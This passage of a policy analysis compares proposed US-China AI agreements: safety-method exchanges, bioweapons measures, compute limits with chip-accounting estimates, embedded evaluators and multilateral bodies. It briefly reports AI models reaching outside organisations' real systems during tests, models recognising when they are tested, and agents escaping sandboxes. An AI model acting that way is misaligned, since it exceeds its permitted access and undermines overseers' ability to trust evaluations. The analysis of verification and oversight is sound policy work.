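Xi raised the subject in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference for the first time. According to People's Daily (2026), he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. But the first of his four proposals was about openness and innovation. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, collects many encouraging statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Such statements are consistent with both readings, so even a large number of them would do little to show which is correct.

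An invented example shows why. Suppose the two readings seem equally likely. If the experts had real influence, there might be a 90% chance of hearing a Chinese leader call for human control of AI. If they were only a cooperative face, the chance might still be 70%, because the words are easy to say. Hearing them should raise one's confidence in the hopeful reading from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. Suppose instead that China delayed an important model because it had failed a test for loss of control. If the chance of this were 30% on the hopeful reading and 5% on the sceptical one, confidence should rise from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

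The most useful evidence would therefore be a decision that followed a specific proposal and went against the interests of the government or a favoured company. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made a proposal that would be easy to trace, which is to give China's cabinet the legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. If that power entered the law and the government used it against a Chinese developer, it would be hard to argue that the experts had no real influence.

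The influence may also run through companies. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Venice statement in 2024. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the company was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Tang may have argued for caution, or the company may have staged the release for commercial reasons. Minutes of the decision would settle the question, but companies in any country seldom publish them.

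The evidence so far supports something between the two readings. The experts have helped give Chinese officials a vocabulary for severe AI risks and have gained a say in technical standards, but there is no public case in which they clearly changed a decision against the wishes of a powerful ministry or company. Foreign scientists can still learn a lot from them about how China tests its models, but should be more careful about treating their agreement as a sign that the government will agree.

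### Russia

Russia seems to have no comparable network. Nobody on the published lists of the first four IDAIS meetings gave a Russian affiliation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi from China among its experts but apparently no one representing Russia. Russia does have experts on AI security, and in 2024 a software institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's Academy of Cryptography and a state cryptography centre founded a research consortium in the field. Its members work mainly on protecting Russian systems. The treason cases against scientists would discourage anyone from starting a more open group, but they are not the only likely cause. Russia has no leading developer of frontier models, so foreign organisers have had less reason to invite Russians, and many Western institutions have cut ties with Russian ones since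 2022. Informal contacts could also exist without any public trace.

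## Proposed agreements compared by what they require of officials

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to deal with AI in stages. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for checking one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

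This order makes sense if the aim is to get signatures quickly, but less sense if the worry is whether officials will comply. A ban that nobody can check depends entirely on the honesty of the people who carry it out. An alert system needs no inspectors, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident notification channel that same week, long before either could verify anything the other did.

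Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 range from swapping test methods to halting the most advanced research. They differ widely in what Chinese and Russian officials would have to know, admit and order others to do.

### Exchanging safety methods

At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without either country accepting binding limits. He said engineers could, for example, discuss how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and how to build a sandbox, an isolated environment that an AI agent cannot leave (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

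These subjects are well chosen because a method for containing an agent reveals little about what the agent can do, while a set of test questions about pathogens would reveal much more. Discussing containment can still reveal capabilities, though, since an engineer who explains why a sandbox failed may have to describe how the model got out.

Officials would need little authority for such an exchange, because nobody would have to order a company to change anything, but they would still need permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the same event that a "green light from the top in China" matters even for modest talks. He suggested starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. Officials who discuss those incidents are unlikely to be accused of leaking.

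Finding the right people may be harder. Asia Society writes that American officials, including those who test models for the Commerce Department, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at conferences both attended. The Chinese side has made at least one offer. In July 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

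The American think tank IFP wants the official dialogue to go further and produce joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. China's industry ministry could ignore a seminar on sandboxes, but it would want a say in any guidelines that might slow Chinese companies down.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Amodei's example of an easy first agreement could mean either a ban on states using AI for biological weapons or joint work to stop terrorists from doing so, and officials would find these two very different.

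The joint work could follow an American model. The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that flag dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. The companies got a usable safeguard, and the government could keep its secrets. China could build its own classifiers for biological and chemical weapons and discuss only the method with foreigners. To build them, it would need scientists who know the secret material and are allowed to talk to company engineers, and the security services presumably watch such people closely.

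Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. An effective agreement might therefore require companies to withhold some models, which would involve the industry ministry and the planning commission. But withholding models can also hurt defenders. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

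A ban on states using AI to make biological weapons would be easier to sign, since the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons however they are made. But the convention still has no way to verify compliance, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its members (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Diplomats could add AI to the convention without learning anything new, and they might be unaware of their own country's secret programme, as some Soviet diplomats probably were of Biopreparat.

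In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Lewis has negotiated with China, so the opinion deserves some weight. The criticism seems fair for a ban without inspections but too harsh for joint work against terrorists, which does not require either government to trust the other's laboratories.

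### Promises by companies

AI companies can also make commitments and hope that foreign rivals follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Safety commitments by companies are common and mostly voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing severe risks.

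A company's promise appeals to an official in Beijing because no one in government has conceded anything to a foreign power. But the company can keep its promise only as long as the state lets it. Anthropic describes Chinese AI laboratories as under the jurisdiction of the party-state. If a minister has told Xi Jinping to expect a new model by spring, an executive who delays it for more tests risks his own career. In Russia, a promise from state-controlled Sberbank would be close to a promise from the government.

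Openness about safety incidents is harder to copy than a written policy. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that Anthropic reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. A Chinese company that published a similar report would embarrass its regulator as well as itself.

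Democratic governments overrule companies too. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models. The same month, a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An American company can at least complain publicly or go to court. Amodei also concedes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

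Chinese officials have a particular reason to be wary of Amodei's plan. He writes that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordinating with China while keeping controls on chip exports. This position is coherent for an American who thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but a Chinese official who persuaded Xi to slow down on these terms could later be accused of helping the United States keep China behind.

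### Limits on training

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, would go much further and postpone AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. The researchers accept that the United States would lose its lead and that verification could leak secrets. They do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and they include a series of smaller steps towards it.

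Chips are easier to count than models, but counting them could still miss some cheating. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of these chips and inspectors cannot account for 2% of their use, because chips break down, sit idle or run jobs that nobody recorded properly. A cheat could then use the equivalent of 2,000 chips without inspectors noticing.

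| Limit on one training run (operations) | Chip-days needed to reach it | Time needed using the unexplained 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | About 4 years |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | About 5 months |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | About 2 weeks |

Counting alone would probably catch a violation at a declared site under the highest limit, but under the lowest, inspectors would need someone to explain what the missing 2% was used for. Detection gets harder as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing and the limit has to come down.

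### An evaluator inside the company

Amodei's answer to the problem of verification is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier AI company, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Suppose that a Chinese developer accepted the same arrangement as part of an agreement with the United States. It might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a rule, for example that no developer may train a model past a certain size until it has passed specified safety tests.
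2. The developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, including to its documents and computer systems.
3. The evaluators compare the company's stated plans with its records of what the chips have been doing. They examine the training process as well as the finished models.
4. They find an anomaly, such as a large training job that appears in no plan.
5. They question the staff, decide whether the explanation is believable, and write a report.
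6. A government body reads the report and decides whether to stop the training and whether to tell the other country.

In the United States, a company can largely decide which evaluators to let in. A Chinese company would probably need approval from the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, and from the army if the company did military work. These bodies would have to keep giving their approval. An official could admit the evaluators in January, then delay a visa in March and blame the paperwork.

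People must also interpret the anomaly. The unexplained job might be a secret model, a customer's project or an experiment that someone forgot to record. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a good test result can be ambiguous too. The evaluators would need help from the engineers who built the model, and each government would need someone who can follow the resulting argument.

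Those engineers are the most exposed to punishment. If one of them admits that the job was military, he has revealed a state secret to foreigners. If he says that he does not know, the evaluators can do little. An American engineer who disclosed classified work could also go to prison, though most work at American AI companies is not classified. The agreement could direct all such questions to one office whose staff the security service had promised not to prosecute.

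Whoever edits the reports also has power. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it could not veto its evaluators' reports but could require narrow redactions. In China the security service would probably decide what to remove, and it might remove the anomaly itself first. Requiring every report to state how much was removed, and on what subject, would help a little.

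Amodei compares the scheme to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors usually represent a state that can fine or close the bank. Foreign evaluators in Shanghai could only report what they saw and would depend on others to act on it.

### Multilateral bodies

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. No major Western democracy is a member, and China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies might otherwise dominate.

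Chinese officials run almost no career risk by working on the organisation, because Xi has endorsed it, and the work requires little technical knowledge. The organisation might still become useful for safety, because it gives officials from many countries a reason to meet regularly. But Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members who joined to get access to AI may not want to discuss withholding it.

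The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a broader forum, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. The scientific panel that informs it has deliberately made no policy recommendations.

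Diplomats can take part in either body without binding the army, a security service or a company, which is why so many governments can join. Governments have not yet reached a more demanding agreement. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

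### The proposals side by side

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the list of agencies is for China.

| Proposal | Technical skill officials need | Career risk to the official | Agencies that must consent | Can outsiders see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety methods | High, but engineers can supply it | Low if the material is public | Foreign and industry ministries, and state security for travel | No, but there is little to gain from it |
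| Joint work on biological and chemical misuse | High and partly secret | High for weapons scientists | Internet regulator, industry ministry, state security, perhaps the army | Partly, by testing released models |
| Ban on AI for biological weapons (Amodei's first stage) | Low | Low for signing, very high for admitting a breach | Foreign ministry and army | No |
| Global alert system (Amodei's last stage) | Enough to recognise a serious incident | High without standing orders to report | Internet regulator, state security, and the army for military incidents | Only if the incident spreads abroad |
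| Company commitments | Low | Low for officials, higher for executives | Internet regulator and industry ministry, informally | Partly, from releases and published tests |
| Embedded evaluators | High | High | Internet regulator, industry ministry, state security, perhaps the army | Only if the evaluators have full access |
| Limits on training, with chip tracking and inspections | High | Very high | All of the above and the planning commission | At large sites, but less easily at small ones |
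| World AI Cooperation Organization | Low | Very low | Foreign ministry and planning commission | It sets no known limits to break |

Amodei's second stage, mutual verification, would need something like the evaluators or the inspections, so it would carry much more career risk for officials than his first stage.

Russia's list of agencies would be shorter, but the FSB would appear in nearly every entry. Russia has no leading AI developer to restrain, so its leaders could support limits on training in principle while still refusing to let anyone into a data centre.

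### Can verification make up for unwilling officials?

Supporters of strong verification think that the quality of officials would matter much less if outsiders could check the important facts. Their best precedent is the strategic arms talks, which relied on satellites. The concentration of AI computing power also helps their case. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. Inspectors could therefore cover most of it by working in two countries, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

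Others doubt that any scheme can survive if an agency does not want it. Asia Society's argument about the expertise–authority gap stops just short of this, but implies that willing leaders are not enough. Lewis told the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Russia's military laboratories, which stayed closed to foreign visitors despite Yeltsin's promises, are a discouraging example.

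The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of verification. Satellites can monitor an agency without its consent, but evaluators need its continuing consent to do their work. Verification can therefore replace trust in officials for large, visible things such as new data centres. It is much less able to replace that trust for a model's behaviour or a small training run inside a legitimate site, and these are likely to matter more as training becomes cheaper.

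To get around reluctant agencies, some engineers have suggested building chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews a licence. An agency that did nothing would then shut down its own computers instead of blocking an inspection. This suits cautious officials, but no army would willingly depend on chips that a foreign government could help switch off.

Agencies in democracies can be unwilling too, and of all these proposals, inspections and embedded evaluators would strain American institutions most. The executive order of June 2026 gave the leading roles in reviewing advanced models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency. Tanner and colleagues point out that it left the position of the government's main model testers uncertain, so it is unclear who in Washington would act on an evaluator's report. Companies, intelligence agencies and Congress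 would also object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and a Chinese general who wanted to keep foreigners out of a data centre could ask for the same clause.
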